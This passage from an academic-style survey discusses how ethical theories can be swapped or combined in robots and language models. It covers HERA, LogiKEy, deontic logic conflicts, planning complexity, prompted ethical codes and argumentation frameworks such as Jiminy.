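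One objection is that HOL is itself a single shared logic, so the same problem arises for it. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto reply that they chose HOL for practical reasons, mainly its expressive power and good provers, and that users can still question and revise the logics defined in it. This reply seems right for ethics, because HOL contains no rule about duties and leaves the designer free to decide which worlds count as acceptable or better.

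Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026), in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, call the logic a "negotiable parameter" and warn against "logical imperialism", the rigid use of one logic for everything. They worry about assumptions that users inherit without noticing. For example, many mathematical libraries define 1/0 as 0 because it simplifies proofs, and later users may mistake this convention for a mathematical truth. A3 could mislead a hospital in the same way if it came built into a robot's software as a technical setting.

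LogiKEy makes such assumptions visible, but overseers must still choose a logic. If they pick SDL, they assume, knowingly or not, that duties never conflict. Adding a new logic also takes work. Benzmüller and colleagues call representing a deontic logic in HOL "an art" and require a proof each time that the definitions capture the intended logic. Like first-order logic, HOL is undecidable. A student project on a version of STIT logic with time met a further limit, because that logic needs infinite models and Isabelle's countermodel search covers only finite ones. People must also interpret vague legal terms.

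Later work has eased some of these problems. By 2026, Isabelle could largely automate the proof that definitions are faithful for propositional and first-order modal logic, but Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto leave other logics to future work. LogiKEy researchers have also applied the framework to the right to know and to mental privacy. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) applies LogiKEy to the reasoning of language models and treats each logic as a module. The options include SDL and an Åqvist-style conditional logic. A program can then check the same argument under different logics, though somebody would still have to decide which result a robot on a hospital ward should use.

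### One format for many theories

Philosophers have tried a different way to cover many theories, which is to fit them all into one format. One version, "consequentializing", takes a theory that does not judge actions by their results and ranks outcomes so that the action the theory requires always has the best outcome. The compliance points for R1 and R2 were a small example. To consequentialize a ban on lying, one counts the lie as part of the outcome and ranks any outcome with a lie below any outcome without one.

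If this worked for every theory, one shared axiom would be enough: an action is permissible if and only if no available alternative ranks higher. Each code would then supply only a ranking. But the philosopher Campbell Brown has argued that some theories do not fit. A complete ranking of finitely many options always has at least one option that nothing outranks, so at least one action is always permissible. No such ranking can represent a theory on which Sartre's student does wrong whatever he chooses. Egoism needs a separate ranking for each robot, because if two egoistic robots want the same battery, one of them ought to aim for an outcome that the other ought to prevent.

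Consequentializing also changes the explanation for the robot's actions. A deontologist's robot should refuse to kill because killing is forbidden, but its proof would instead rest on another outcome ranking higher. The overseers are supposed to read these proofs, so if they reject the robot's reason for doing the right thing, it is only partly running their code.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed a more flexible format in 2017. They describe a moral theory by specifying which properties of actions matter in a given context and how sets of those properties compare. Let N(x, K) be the set of relevant properties that action x has in context K. Then x is permissible in K if and only if N(x, K) ranks at least as high as N(y, K) for every available action y. For a utilitarian, the only relevant property of an action is how much happiness it produces. For a deontologist, it is relevant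 whether an action is a killing, and any set that includes this property may rank below any set that does not.

This format keeps the reasons separate from the verdicts. Two theories can permit exactly the same actions but differ about which properties matter, and a proof could show the difference. The format can also represent a dilemma. If the student's two options, staying with his mother and leaving to fight, are incomparable, neither ranks at least as high as the other, so he has no permissible action. But a set of permissible actions does not show which of them are supererogatory, so a theory that recognizes supererogatory actions needs more than that set.

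The main difficulty for a robot is the number of possible sets of properties. Twenty properties that an action may or may not have form more than a million sets, so the overseers need a short rule for comparing them. A utilitarian has one, and so does a deontologist with a few strict prohibitions. Dancy's particularism fits the format only if the relevant properties may change from one context to the next. The mathematics allows this, because N can be any function of the context, but if the changes follow no pattern, nobody can write N as a finite set of axioms for a prover to use.

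## How have other systems made the ethical theory exchangeable?

In the mid-2000s, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built a separate program for each of two ethical theories. Jeremy, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, recommends the action that produces the greatest net pleasure. For each action, the user lists the people affected and estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each would feel (from 2 to −2), for how many days, and with what probability. The program multiplies the three numbers for each person and adds the results. A treatment with a 50% chance of giving one patient great pleasure for three days would score 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.

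W.D. follows the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. The user enters how far each action would fulfil or violate each duty. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case, so the Andersons had to supply one. Anyone who switches from Jeremy to W.D. has to describe the case again, because nobody can tell from figures about pleasure whether somebody broke a promise.

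### One description, several principles

A later system, HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), can apply several ethical principles to the same description of a case. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel argue in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* that a robot should know several philosophical views, so they did not try to choose the correct one. Their software takes a description and a principle, and reports whether an action is permissible and which of the principle's conditions it meets. Each principle is written as a formula, so the user changes the theory by supplying a different formula. The talking robot IMMANUEL uses HERA to discuss dilemmas with people and explain its verdicts.

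The description is a *causal agency model*, which has six parts:

- A, the actions
- C, the possible consequences
- F, equations that determine when each consequence occurs
- I, what the agent intends by each action
- u, a whole number for each action and consequence, positive if it is good and negative if it is bad
- W, the options, each of which contains exactly one action

Every action and consequence is either true or false. No consequence can depend on itself, even indirectly, so the equations determine which consequences are true once the agent has chosen an action.

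In one of the group's examples, a robot cares for the elderly Mr. Smith, who will not exercise. The robot could tell him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. This is a lie, but it would work. The equations are:

false_belief := lie

motivated := false_belief

exercises := motivated

healthy := exercises

The sign := means that the left side is true exactly when the right side is. The values are −1 for a false belief, 5 for being healthy and −5 for being unhealthy. The robot intends Mr. Smith to be healthy.

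Under the **utilitarian principle**, an option w is permissible if and only if U(w) ≥ U(w′) for every alternative w′, where U(w) is the sum of the values of all consequences in w. Lying scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores −5, so the robot is permitted to lie but not to refrain.

**Pareto principle.** An option is permissible if and only if no other option dominates it. Option w dominates w′ if it keeps all the good consequences of w′, adds no bad ones, and improves on w′ in at least one respect. Lying adds a false belief, and not lying gives up the benefit to Mr. Smith's health, so neither option dominates the other and both are permissible.

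**Double effect.** HERA's version resembles the Rensselaer group's, and the condition that matters here is that no bad consequence is a means to a good one. For all consequences c and c′:

¬(c ⇝ c′ ∧ u(c) < 0 ∧ u(c′) > 0)

The arrow ⇝ stands for a "but-for" cause, meaning that c and c′ both happen and c′ would not have happened without c. To test this, the program sets *false_belief* to false and leaves the other equations unchanged. Mr. Smith is then neither motivated nor healthy. His false belief is therefore a means to his health, so the robot is not allowed to lie.

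| Principle | Lie | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Forbidden |
| Pareto | Permissible | Permissible |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Not applicable |

The last entry is "not applicable" because refraining causes nothing in the model, although elsewhere in the same paper the researchers call it permissible.

This comparison keeps the case, the language and the software the same, so the verdict on lying changes only because the principle does. The Rensselaer experiments had no comparison of this kind.

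### What each principle needs from the description

HERA can change principles so easily because whoever builds the model has already included everything the principles need. Lindner and Möllney's *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* adds a deontological principle, which permits any action that is not bad in itself, and a do-no-harm principle, which forbids actions that cause something bad. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, describes a principle based on Kant's rule against using people merely as a means. It requires that anyone an action uses as a means also benefits from one of the action's goals.

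| Principle | What it uses besides the actions and equations |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The values of all consequences |
| Pareto | Whether each consequence is good or bad, but not how good or bad |
| Deontological | The value of the action itself |
| Do-no-harm | Which consequences are bad, and which of them the action causes |
| Double effect | The values of the action and its consequences, the intentions, and what causes what |
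| Kantian | The people affected, whether each effect is good or bad for them, and the goals |

The Kantian principle does not use any of the numbers in Mr. Smith's case. A modeller would have to add that the false belief affects him badly, that health affects him well, and that his health is the goal. The principle then permits the lie, because Mr. Smith is both the means and the person who benefits. Kant famously condemned even well-meant lies, so this formula captures only part of his theory.

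Assigning the numbers involves ethical choices too. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel suggest that a deontologist could give the value −1 to the lie itself instead of to the false belief. Double effect would still forbid lying, but now because the act itself is bad, whether or not it serves as a means. The utilitarian principle adds up only consequences, so it would no longer count anything against the lie. If the lie did nothing for Mr. Smith's health, the utilitarian principle would forbid it under the original description and permit it under the deontologist's.

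Lindner and Möllney found the same problem in a trolley case with one person on each track. Their deontological principle permits pulling the lever because they gave that action a value of 0. In many textbooks, deontology forbids it, and a modeller can get that verdict by making the value negative. Lindner and Möllney conclude that a moral judgement depends on how people model the situation as well as on the principle.

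Bringsjord and colleagues kept the ethical code apart from an ontology they called ethics-free. One could try the same with HERA by putting the values and intentions in the ethical code and treating the equations as plain facts. But HERA's principles also share a definition of cause. In another of HERA's examples, an overloaded boat will sink and drown all four people aboard unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. Double effect permits this because throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, since he would drown anyway. Many people would say the crew killed him. To get that result, a modeller would have to change the definition of cause, which could change the verdicts of every principle that uses it.

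A robot can also learn the values from people, but how much it learns from an observation depends on its ethical principle. In an example called Cake or Death, a robot does not know whether it is good to bake three people a cake or to kill them. It starts with equal belief in all four combinations of good and bad, then sees somebody praise a cake. Under double effect, its belief that baking is permissible rises from 0.50 to 0.80. Under utilitarianism, that belief stays at 0.50 because killing might be even better, and it rises to 0.80 only after the robot sees somebody condemn a death. A robot that has learned enough to act under one principle may therefore need more evidence after switching to another.

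### The house that would not evacuate

Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, and her colleagues built HERA into JUNO, an agent that perceives its surroundings and updates the model. In one of their models of a smart home, being able to see has a value of 10 by day and 0 at night, and being awake at night has a value of −1. The Kantian principle does not use these numbers, so the modeller has to record separately that being awake at night is bad for the residents, even though the −1 already represents this.

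A more serious problem appeared when the group applied double effect to a fire at night. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give a simplified version, in which ∨ means "or":

lights_on := turn_lights_on

people_can_see := lights_on ∨ daylight

people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt ∧ people_can_see

people_are_safe := people_leave_house ∨ ¬danger_in_house

Having the lights on has a value of −1, because they consume electricity, and people's safety has a value of 10. The researchers expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone. But without the lights nobody could see the way out, so the lights are a but-for cause of people's safety. Because the lights also have a negative value, they are a bad means to a good end, so double effect forbade the evacuation.

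The researchers who built the system could not agree on how to resolve this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, and giving the −1 to the electricity use instead. Using electricity does not help anyone see, so it becomes a side effect.

Under the utilitarian principle, evacuating with the lights on scores 9 however the modeller records the electricity, and no other option scores higher. The problem would therefore stay hidden in a house that had always run on utilitarianism, and owners who then switched to double effect might discover it only during a fire.

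Moving the −1 is also not quite enough for the printed example, because double effect requires the agent to intend something good. The example lists only two intended consequences, that the lights are on and that people leave the house, and neither has a positive value. Somebody would have to add people's safety as an intention. In an earlier version by Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, leaving the house also has a value of −1. Leaving is a means to safety, so double effect would forbid that evacuation even if the electricity were a side effect.

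Some researchers hope to avoid such mistakes by having the people affected approve the rules and values. Dennis and Fisher think their example shows that approval is not enough, because each line looks like common sense and the mistake comes from combining them. They therefore also test particular scenarios. In this case, they tried to verify that the house always evacuates people in a fire, whatever the time of day. This test does not depend on double effect, so it can remain when the theory changes. But it contains an ethical judgement, so an owner who insists on it will reject any theory that sometimes forbids evacuation.

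### How long does it take to check a plan?

Even with a complete and correct description, some principles are much harder to apply than others. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) extended HERA's principles from single actions to plans and proved how hard it is, in the worst case, to check whether a plan is permissible.

| Principle | What would make the plan impermissible | Difficulty of checking |
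|---|---|---|
| Deontology | It contains a bad action | Polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm | Skipping some of its actions would avoid a harm | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | A harm is a means to a goal, or the plan fails one of the easier conditions | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | Some other plan would lead to a better final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's First Law | Some other plan would prevent a harm | PSPACE-complete |

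For deontology, a program looks up the value of each action, so a plan with 20 actions takes 20 steps. For do-no-harm, it may have to consider every combination of actions that the robot could skip, and 20 actions have 1,048,576 combinations. This problem is co-NP-complete, which roughly means that a program given the right combination can quickly confirm that a plan is impermissible, but nobody knows a method that quickly confirms every permissible plan. For utilitarianism, the program must also consider plans that the robot did not propose, including longer ones. That problem is PSPACE-complete. Such problems can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but computer scientists believe they are harder than co-NP-complete ones.

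Suppose a robot switches on an electric light and lights a candle to make an object visible. If the program deletes the effect of only one of these actions, the room is still bright and the object is still visible, so the light in the room does not seem to be a means to anything. The program can identify the light as a means only by deleting both effects. Lindner and colleagues point out that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's account of means leaves out such combinations.

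These are worst-case results for particular definitions, and many everyday plans will be easy to check under any principle. Checking plans under deontology is also fast here partly because the modeller has already decided which actions are bad. The researchers gave a value of 0 to switching a trolley to another track and −1 to pushing a man in front of it, so the program only has to look up a distinction that philosophers have argued over for decades. A robot that had to work out which actions are wrong would need much more time.

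If a hospital replaces a deontological code with a utilitarian one, its robot may therefore no longer decide in time. Engineers could have the robot compare only a few plans, but somebody would have to choose which ones, and the robot might miss the best plan. A new principle can also leave a robot with no permissible plan. Doing nothing always satisfies the do-no-harm principle, but in both trolley cases it violates this version of Asimov's law, because the robot could have prevented some of the harm.

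*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) treats ethical theories as efficient strategies for different kinds of problem instead of rival accounts of moral truth. An agent with limited resources has to trade off how many beings it considers against how deeply it reasons about them, and different theories suit different trade-offs. On this view, a robot might reasonably change theories when it has less time. But a deontologist's reason for thinking that killing is wrong is not that the rule is quick to check, and a utilitarian who uses simple rules in a hurry has not changed theories.

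### Planning when the outcome is uncertain

HERA's equations fix the outcome of each action, but the outcomes of a real robot's actions can be uncertain. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) built a planner that accepts several theories. Each theory comes with a definition of the information it uses, a way to extract this information from each step of a plan, a way to combine it across uncertain outcomes, and an order of preference.

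Their example concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 40% chance of surviving each hour, and his next delivery is two hours away. If he steals, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. With a value of −10 for each death, the expected utility of stealing is:

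0.6 × 0 + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5

If Hal waits, his chance of surviving both hours is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which gives an expected utility of −8.4. A utilitarian would therefore steal. Under an absolute ban on theft, all that matters is whether an action breaks the law, and any chance of breaking it counts as a violation, so Hal must wait. Each theory needs its own way of handling probability as well as its own axioms.

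A larger version of the problem covers 200 minutes in steps of ten. One theory is concerned only with Hal and another only with Carla. When both had equal priority, the chosen plan had expected scores of −8.93 for Hal and −1.10 for Carla. When Carla's theory took priority, her score rose to 0 and Hal's fell to −10.21. The planner took between 52 and 77 milliseconds across the set-ups, so changing the priorities was easy once somebody had encoded the theories.

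The planner assumes that moral worth adds up over time, so which next step is better doesn't depend on what came before. Some ideas of fairness violate this assumption. For example, which patient should get the next free bed may depend on who got the last one. A modeller could add this history to the information the theory tracks, but that would mean changing more than the theory.

Kolker and colleagues also describe an earlier framework, the Ethically Compliant Autonomous System, which separates the robot's task from its ethics. The robot does its task as well as it can while constrained by a moral principle. Overseers can exchange the principle without changing the task, but there may be no plan that satisfies the new principle.

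In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward, so one could try to exchange the theory by exchanging the reward. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) criticizes a proposal of this kind by David Abel and colleagues, arguing that maximizing a reward signal does little to make behaviour moral unless the signal measures what is morally right. Someone still has to translate the theory into rewards, and the program's success at earning them does not show that the translation was correct.

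### Giving a code to a language model

A language model's text input can include an ethical code, which its overseers can replace by editing a few sentences. This code is added to whatever rules the company that built the model trained into it. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argued in 2023 that machine learning cannot express an ethical theory. Their argument is somewhat persuasive for a network that has only learned from examples, since nobody can find a rule against stealing in it, but it is weaker for a language model that has been given a written code.

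Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, proposed using language models in this way. They wanted models to be neutral between values and good at reasoning, so that developers or users could supply the values in the prompt. They define an ethical policy as a ranking of moral principles, which may come from any theory and can be more or less specific:

| Level | Example |
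|---|---|
| 2, the most abstract | Loyalty over objective impartiality |
| 1 | Loyalty towards a friend over professional impartiality |
| 0, the most specific | Loyalty towards her friend Aisha over the scientific norms of publishing |

The example concerns Monica, who did most of the work on a research paper. Her friend Aisha fell ill during the project and now needs to be first author to get into a PhD programme. Any of the three policies could favour giving Aisha the credit, but the model has to work out more for itself under an abstract policy. If the policy does not settle the question, the model should report that it cannot resolve the dilemma. The 2006 robot similarly consults its overseers when it cannot find a verdict.

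Rao and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI's GPT series. GPT-4 reasoned almost perfectly from the policies, but GPT-3 and ChatGPT had strong biases of their own. When the researchers told ChatGPT that Monica valued other people's well-being above her professional responsibilities, it still argued that she should stay first author. Most of the models, including GPT-4, also favoured values more common in Western and English-speaking societies. These models are now old, but the test shows how an exchange can fail in a language model. A prover given a new code no longer uses the old axioms, whereas values from training may still influence a language model.

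*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Only 13 (19%) test whether users can steer a model towards a different ethical profile, for example through the prompt, whereas 52 compare the model's verdicts with reference answers. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim) tests the effect of explicit moral guidance on GPT's decisions in trolley problems and similar dilemmas. Without guidance, those decisions differed markedly from those of human subjects. Guidance influenced GPT-3.5, but the overall results were mixed.

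Some researchers use a standard prompt with a blank for the theory. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the model to judge a scenario as a believer in one ethical framework, and then as a believer in another. The model must then report whether its judgment has changed and give a final answer. A user can change the theory just by filling in the blank differently, but the model can apply the new theory only if its training or input includes enough information about it.

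In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a small model to argue from assigned ethical theories. They combined each of 156 dilemmas from classic novels with five frameworks: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. For each of the 780 prompts, the model wrote eight answers and compared them in pairs. It was rewarded for the answers whose arguments it judged better.

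The training did not push the model towards one school. It changed the model's style in much the same way under every framework, with 86% of the measured features shifting in the same direction under all five. For example, the model used more words like "must" and "should". It also used fewer Kantian terms when arguing as a Kantian, down from 21.9 per 1,000 words to 18.9. But style does not show whether the verdicts follow from the assigned theory, and the training rewarded the quality of the argument.

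The researchers also tested the model on moral questions without an assigned theory. Swapping the order of the two options changed the original model's verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous cases, and training reduced this to 6.6%. Its moral judgement did not improve. It still sided with whoever told the story, even when the other party told it instead, in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. Its accuracy on a test about the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

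Larger models can be more consistent. When asked which of two arguments people would prefer, the small model changed its answer with the order of the arguments in 22.7% of the clearest cases, and a larger model did so in 2.6%. In logic, the order of the premises never affects what follows from them. A hospital that gives its ethical code to a language model can change the code quickly, but it would have to test whether the model applies the new code the same way to every patient, however the staff describe the case.

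### Turning written rules into formulas

One way to combine the two approaches is to have a language model write the formulas and a logic program check them. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) is a prototype for robots. An expert describes the robot's task and supplies broad principles, such as beneficence and privacy. The language model proposes specific rules, which the expert can review and rank before passing them to a planning program. Changing the principles then takes much less manual work, although somebody has to review the new rules each time.

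Amazon Web Services announced a commercial tool with a related purpose in 2024. Its Automated Reasoning checks turn a company's written policy into logical rules and test a language model's answers against them. Such a tool has to translate the policy into logic once and then translate every answer it checks, and it can make mistakes in either step.

Suppose a hospital's policy states that a robot may enter a patient's room at night only if a nurse has agreed. The correct formula is

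MayEnter → NurseAgreed

but a language model could easily write it the wrong way round:

NurseAgreed → MayEnter

A chatbot then tells a visitor that the robot may enter although no nurse has agreed. This answer contradicts the correct formula but not the reversed one, so a program that checks for contradictions using the reversed one would accept the answer, even though all the program's logical steps would be valid.

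A robot that needs proof of permission has the opposite problem. The correct formula alone would never let it enter a room, because "only if" states a necessary condition for permission, not a sufficient one. The reversed formula would let the robot enter whenever a nurse agreed, which the hospital probably also wanted. The policy therefore needs both formulas, but a faithful translation of the English sentence supplies only one.

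De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a logic program to test dilemmas taken from novels. A language model translated each dilemma into a premise P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. The program checked whether the agent could fulfil each duty on its own but not both together, which means that P ∧ D₁ and P ∧ D₂ can each be true but P ∧ D₁ ∧ D₂ cannot. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The other 29 may have been false dilemmas or bad translations, and the test does not distinguish between the two.

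Passing the test does not show that a translation is right either. In *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean must decide whether to reveal his identity to save a man the court has mistaken for him. A language model could write that he cannot both reveal himself and stay silent, and the three conditions would hold. They would also hold if the translation misstated his reason for wanting to stay silent, because the program checks only how the formulas relate to each other. Someone who knows the novel has to check that the formulas match it, just as someone who knows the hospital has to check its rules.

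## Can one robot follow several codes at once?

In every exchange described so far, a new code replaced the old one. But Bringsjord and colleagues suggested in 2006 that overseers could combine ethical theories in one hospital robot, with utilitarian rules for painkiller doses and perhaps deontological rules for mercy killing. They gave this idea one sentence and did not formalize it.

By 2023, after considerable work on formalizing the main ethical theories, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu had found that the theories appear to be "pairwise inconsistent", meaning that any two contradict each other. They describe this serious problem in their part of the paper by Nallur and colleagues, and say their own solution is still "insufficiently developed" to share. They also note that Confucian ethics rejects the doctrine of double effect, so two of the views they have worked on conflict directly.

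Such a conflict can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose a robot's axioms are that an act is obligatory if and only if it maximizes happiness, and that killing is forbidden. These are consistent as long as no killing maximizes happiness, so checking the axioms alone would not reveal a problem. The contradiction appears only when the facts include a case where killing a patient would produce more happiness than any alternative.

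Other combinations have odd consequences from the start. If an act is obligatory if and only if it maximizes happiness, and also if and only if God commands it, then God commands exactly the acts that maximize happiness. A robot with both axioms could work out God's commands by adding up happiness, a result few supporters of either theory would want.

### From one conflict to any conclusion

Suppose a dying patient is in severe pain, and the only dose of morphine that would relieve it may also shorten her life. Let d mean that the robot gives her this dose. The utilitarian dosage rules yield O d, and the deontological rules on killing yield O ¬d. In SDL, whose axiom A3 rules out conflicting duties, the prover can continue as follows:

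1. O d, from the dosage rules.
2. O ¬d, from the rules on killing.
3. ¬O ¬d, from line 1 by A3.
4. O ¬d ∨ r, from line 2, where r is any formula at all.
5. r, from lines 3 and 4.

Line 4 holds because a true statement stays true when "or" and another statement are added to it. Line 3 then excludes the first half, which leaves r. Since r can be any formula, the prover can prove both that ending another patient's life support is permissible and that it is forbidden. A robot that acts on any proof of permission could therefore do anything, and overseers who checked its proof would find no mistake in the reasoning.

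Even without A3, a single conflict makes everything obligatory in SDL. A different proof from the earlier one makes it easier to see which rules are responsible:

1. O d and O ¬d, from the two codes.
2. O(d ∧ ¬d), by *aggregation*, which combines two duties into a duty to do both.
3. (d ∧ ¬d) → x is a theorem for any x, because everything follows from a contradiction.
4. O x, by *inheritance*, which makes whatever follows from a duty a duty too.

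The robot now has a duty to do something impossible, which implies a duty to perform every action and a duty to omit it. Every action is therefore both obligatory and forbidden, and none is permissible. A robot that must prove an action permissible before taking it would do nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collapse of Conflicts into Impossible Obligations* points out that systems with these rules cannot distinguish two conflicting duties from a single duty to bring about a contradiction. That seems wrong in the case of the dying patient, because the robot can give the dose or withhold it, and neither code requires it to do both.

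*Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance* (Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus, 2012) describes three ways to block the proof, each with a drawback. Designers can reject the principle that everything follows from a contradiction, but they then usually lose some ordinary inferences, such as "she is in bed 1 or bed 2, and not in bed 1, so she is in bed 2". They can instead give up aggregation, but then a robot with a duty to check for allergies and a duty to give medication cannot conclude that it ought to do both. Or they can give up inheritance, but then a robot with a duty to wash and dress a wound cannot conclude that it ought to dress it.

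The logician Lou Goble proposed a compromise in which inheritance applies only to duties that are explicitly permissible. A designer would then have to add a formula stating that washing and dressing the wound is permissible. If the designer adds such a formula for something another code forbids, the contradiction returns. Strasser and colleagues therefore developed *adaptive* logics, which treat duties as free of conflict until a conflict appears, and then withdraw the conclusions that relied on that assumption. When the codes do not conflict, the robot reaches the same conclusions as it would in SDL.

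*Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) lists Goble's requirements for a logic of this kind. The logic must treat conflicting duties as consistent, must not make everything obligatory, and should explain why familiar arguments about duties seem valid. A logic can meet all three requirements and still leave the robot with both O d and O ¬d. The conflict no longer affects the robot's duties to other patients, but the robot still needs a way to decide about the morphine.

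### Separate domains and fixed priorities

The 2006 suggestion gives each code its own domain. A designer could write the axioms so that the utilitarian rules apply only to doses and the deontological rules only to killings. This works for a routine dose of paracetamol, but a lethal dose of morphine falls into both domains.

The overseers could apply the rules on killing to every dose that is likely to kill. They would then have to choose a threshold for the risk of death, and a threshold of 1% would cover many more doses than one of 50%. Or they could decide that a dose counts as killing only if the robot intends the patient to die, which brings in part of the doctrine of double effect. Either way, they would be adding an ethical rule that neither code contains.

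They could also rank the codes. The planner by Kolker and colleagues uses a lower-ranked theory only to choose between options that tie under the higher-ranked ones. If an absolute ban on causing death comes first and any chance of breaking it counts as a violation, a one-in-a-million risk of killing the patient rules out the morphine, however much pain she is in. If the utilitarian rules come first, a slight gain in total happiness can justify killing her.

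Kolker and colleagues also allow theories to have equal rank. Their planner then uses a procedure based on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *hypothetical retrospection*, in which people judge a decision by looking back on it from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome is open to a justified objection under a theory if another plan could have turned out better by that theory's standard and was also expected to do so. The planner chooses the plan least likely to end in a justified objection.

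In one example, Hal, a diabetic, can steal his neighbour's insulin or wait two hours for his own. If utilitarianism and an absolute ban on theft have equal rank, the procedure favours waiting because it is less likely to lead to an objection. If he waits, he dies with probability 0.84, and a utilitarian can then object that stealing had the higher expected utility and might have saved everyone. If he steals, a supporter of the ban can object whatever happens, so the probability of an objection is 1.

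This avoids measuring a death against a theft on one scale. But it counts objections without considering how serious they are. If Hal had to break an absolute ban on walking across his neighbour's lawn instead, the calculation would be the same and he would still have to wait. Someone has to decide whether such a ban deserves the same rank as a theory under which he should be kept alive.

### Rules that give way

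Ranking whole theories is crude, so designers can rank individual rules instead. A *defeasible* rule holds unless a stronger one defeats it. The robot might have a rule that it normally ought to relieve severe pain and a stronger one that it normally ought not to give a dose that may kill. If the morphine that would relieve a patient's pain may also kill them, the robot concludes only that it ought to withhold the morphine. For patients who can safely take the dose, the first rule still applies.

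The prover must first detect that two rules conflict, which is difficult when they use different words. For example, one code may require morphine while another forbids opioids. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) detects such conflicts using inheritance, the same principle that helped turn one conflict into a duty to do anything. Giving morphine entails giving an opioid, so a duty to give morphine implies a duty to give an opioid, which the second code forbids.

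If neither rule is stronger, a cautious defeasible logic derives neither duty. Whether the dose is then permissible depends on whether the logic derives permissions from conflicting norms. Governatori and Mullins raise the general question of whether it should in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*. If the logic derives a permission, the robot may give the morphine. Otherwise, a robot that needs proof of permission has to withhold the dose at least until its overseers decide, which leaves the patient in pain.

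### Weighing arguments

In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues developed a method for an "adjudicator", an artificial agent that receives conflicting reports from others. In their example, a military squad wants to know whether it may destroy an old hospital building. The adjudicator applies the doctrine of double effect, and the open question is whether the attack would do enough net good.

A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside, so an attack would achieve nothing. A low-altitude drone malfunctions and gives no usable answer. Radar then detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. After a repair, the low-altitude drone sees that the two people are civilians with a car engine. The adjudicator assigns one of four levels of strength to the belief that the attack fails the test, based on how many agents hold that belief, how many hold the opposite one and how many hold neither. The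 level falls from 3 to 2 and then 1 as the reports arrive, but returns to 3 after the last one, so the adjudicator does not approve the attack.

The drones that oppose the attack contradict each other, since one believes that the building is empty and the other that it contains civilians. The first drone is wrong, but its report still counts, and without it the final reports would be tied at one each.

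The method is even less suitable for choosing between codes. Several independent sensors that agree are usually better evidence than one. But if the overseers install three versions of utilitarianism and one deontological code, a three-to-one majority reflects only their choice of what to install. Bringsjord and colleagues say they do not focus on ethical dilemmas in this paper. Their example has only one ethical principle, so the conflict is entirely about facts.

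They do discuss the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that, roughly, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets certain reasonable conditions unless one individual is a dictator. They reply that their agents send arguments as well as preferences, and that the adjudicator is more like a "philosopher king" who considers them all than a dictator. Before the adjudicator could settle a conflict between codes, someone would have to specify what makes one moral argument stronger than another.

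*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) applies argumentation more directly to conflicts between codes. In its example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The house can do nothing, alert only the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. It has norms from the family, the manufacturer and the law, and each norm comes with the values it promotes.

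The software builds arguments from these norms and looks for sets whose arguments do not attack each other and can counter every attack from outside the set. The teenager could argue that smoking for medical reasons should not count as illegal, but the house has observed that the smoking is recreational, so that argument fails. Two sets of arguments remain. One supports calling the police and promotes legality and health. The other opposes calling them and promotes health, responsibility, autonomy, privacy and the customer's good.

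To choose, the software needs a ranking of the values and a rule for comparing sets of them. In the example, legality ranks first and health last. Under the "democratic" rule, one set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains a value that ranks at least as high. The first set contains legality, which outranks everything in the second, so the house calls the police. Under the "elitist" rule, one set is at least as good as another if all its values rank at least as high as some single value in the other. Both sets contain health, the lowest value, so they tie.

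Moving autonomy to the top of the ranking would reverse the democratic result, and the house would not call the police. Liao and colleagues assume that somebody has supplied the ranking. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), the Jiminy system first checks whether the relations between the stakeholders' arguments settle the matter, and then whether combining their norms does. It uses rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the given context only if both checks fail. This means one party overrules another less often, but someone still has to write the rules for the hardest cases.

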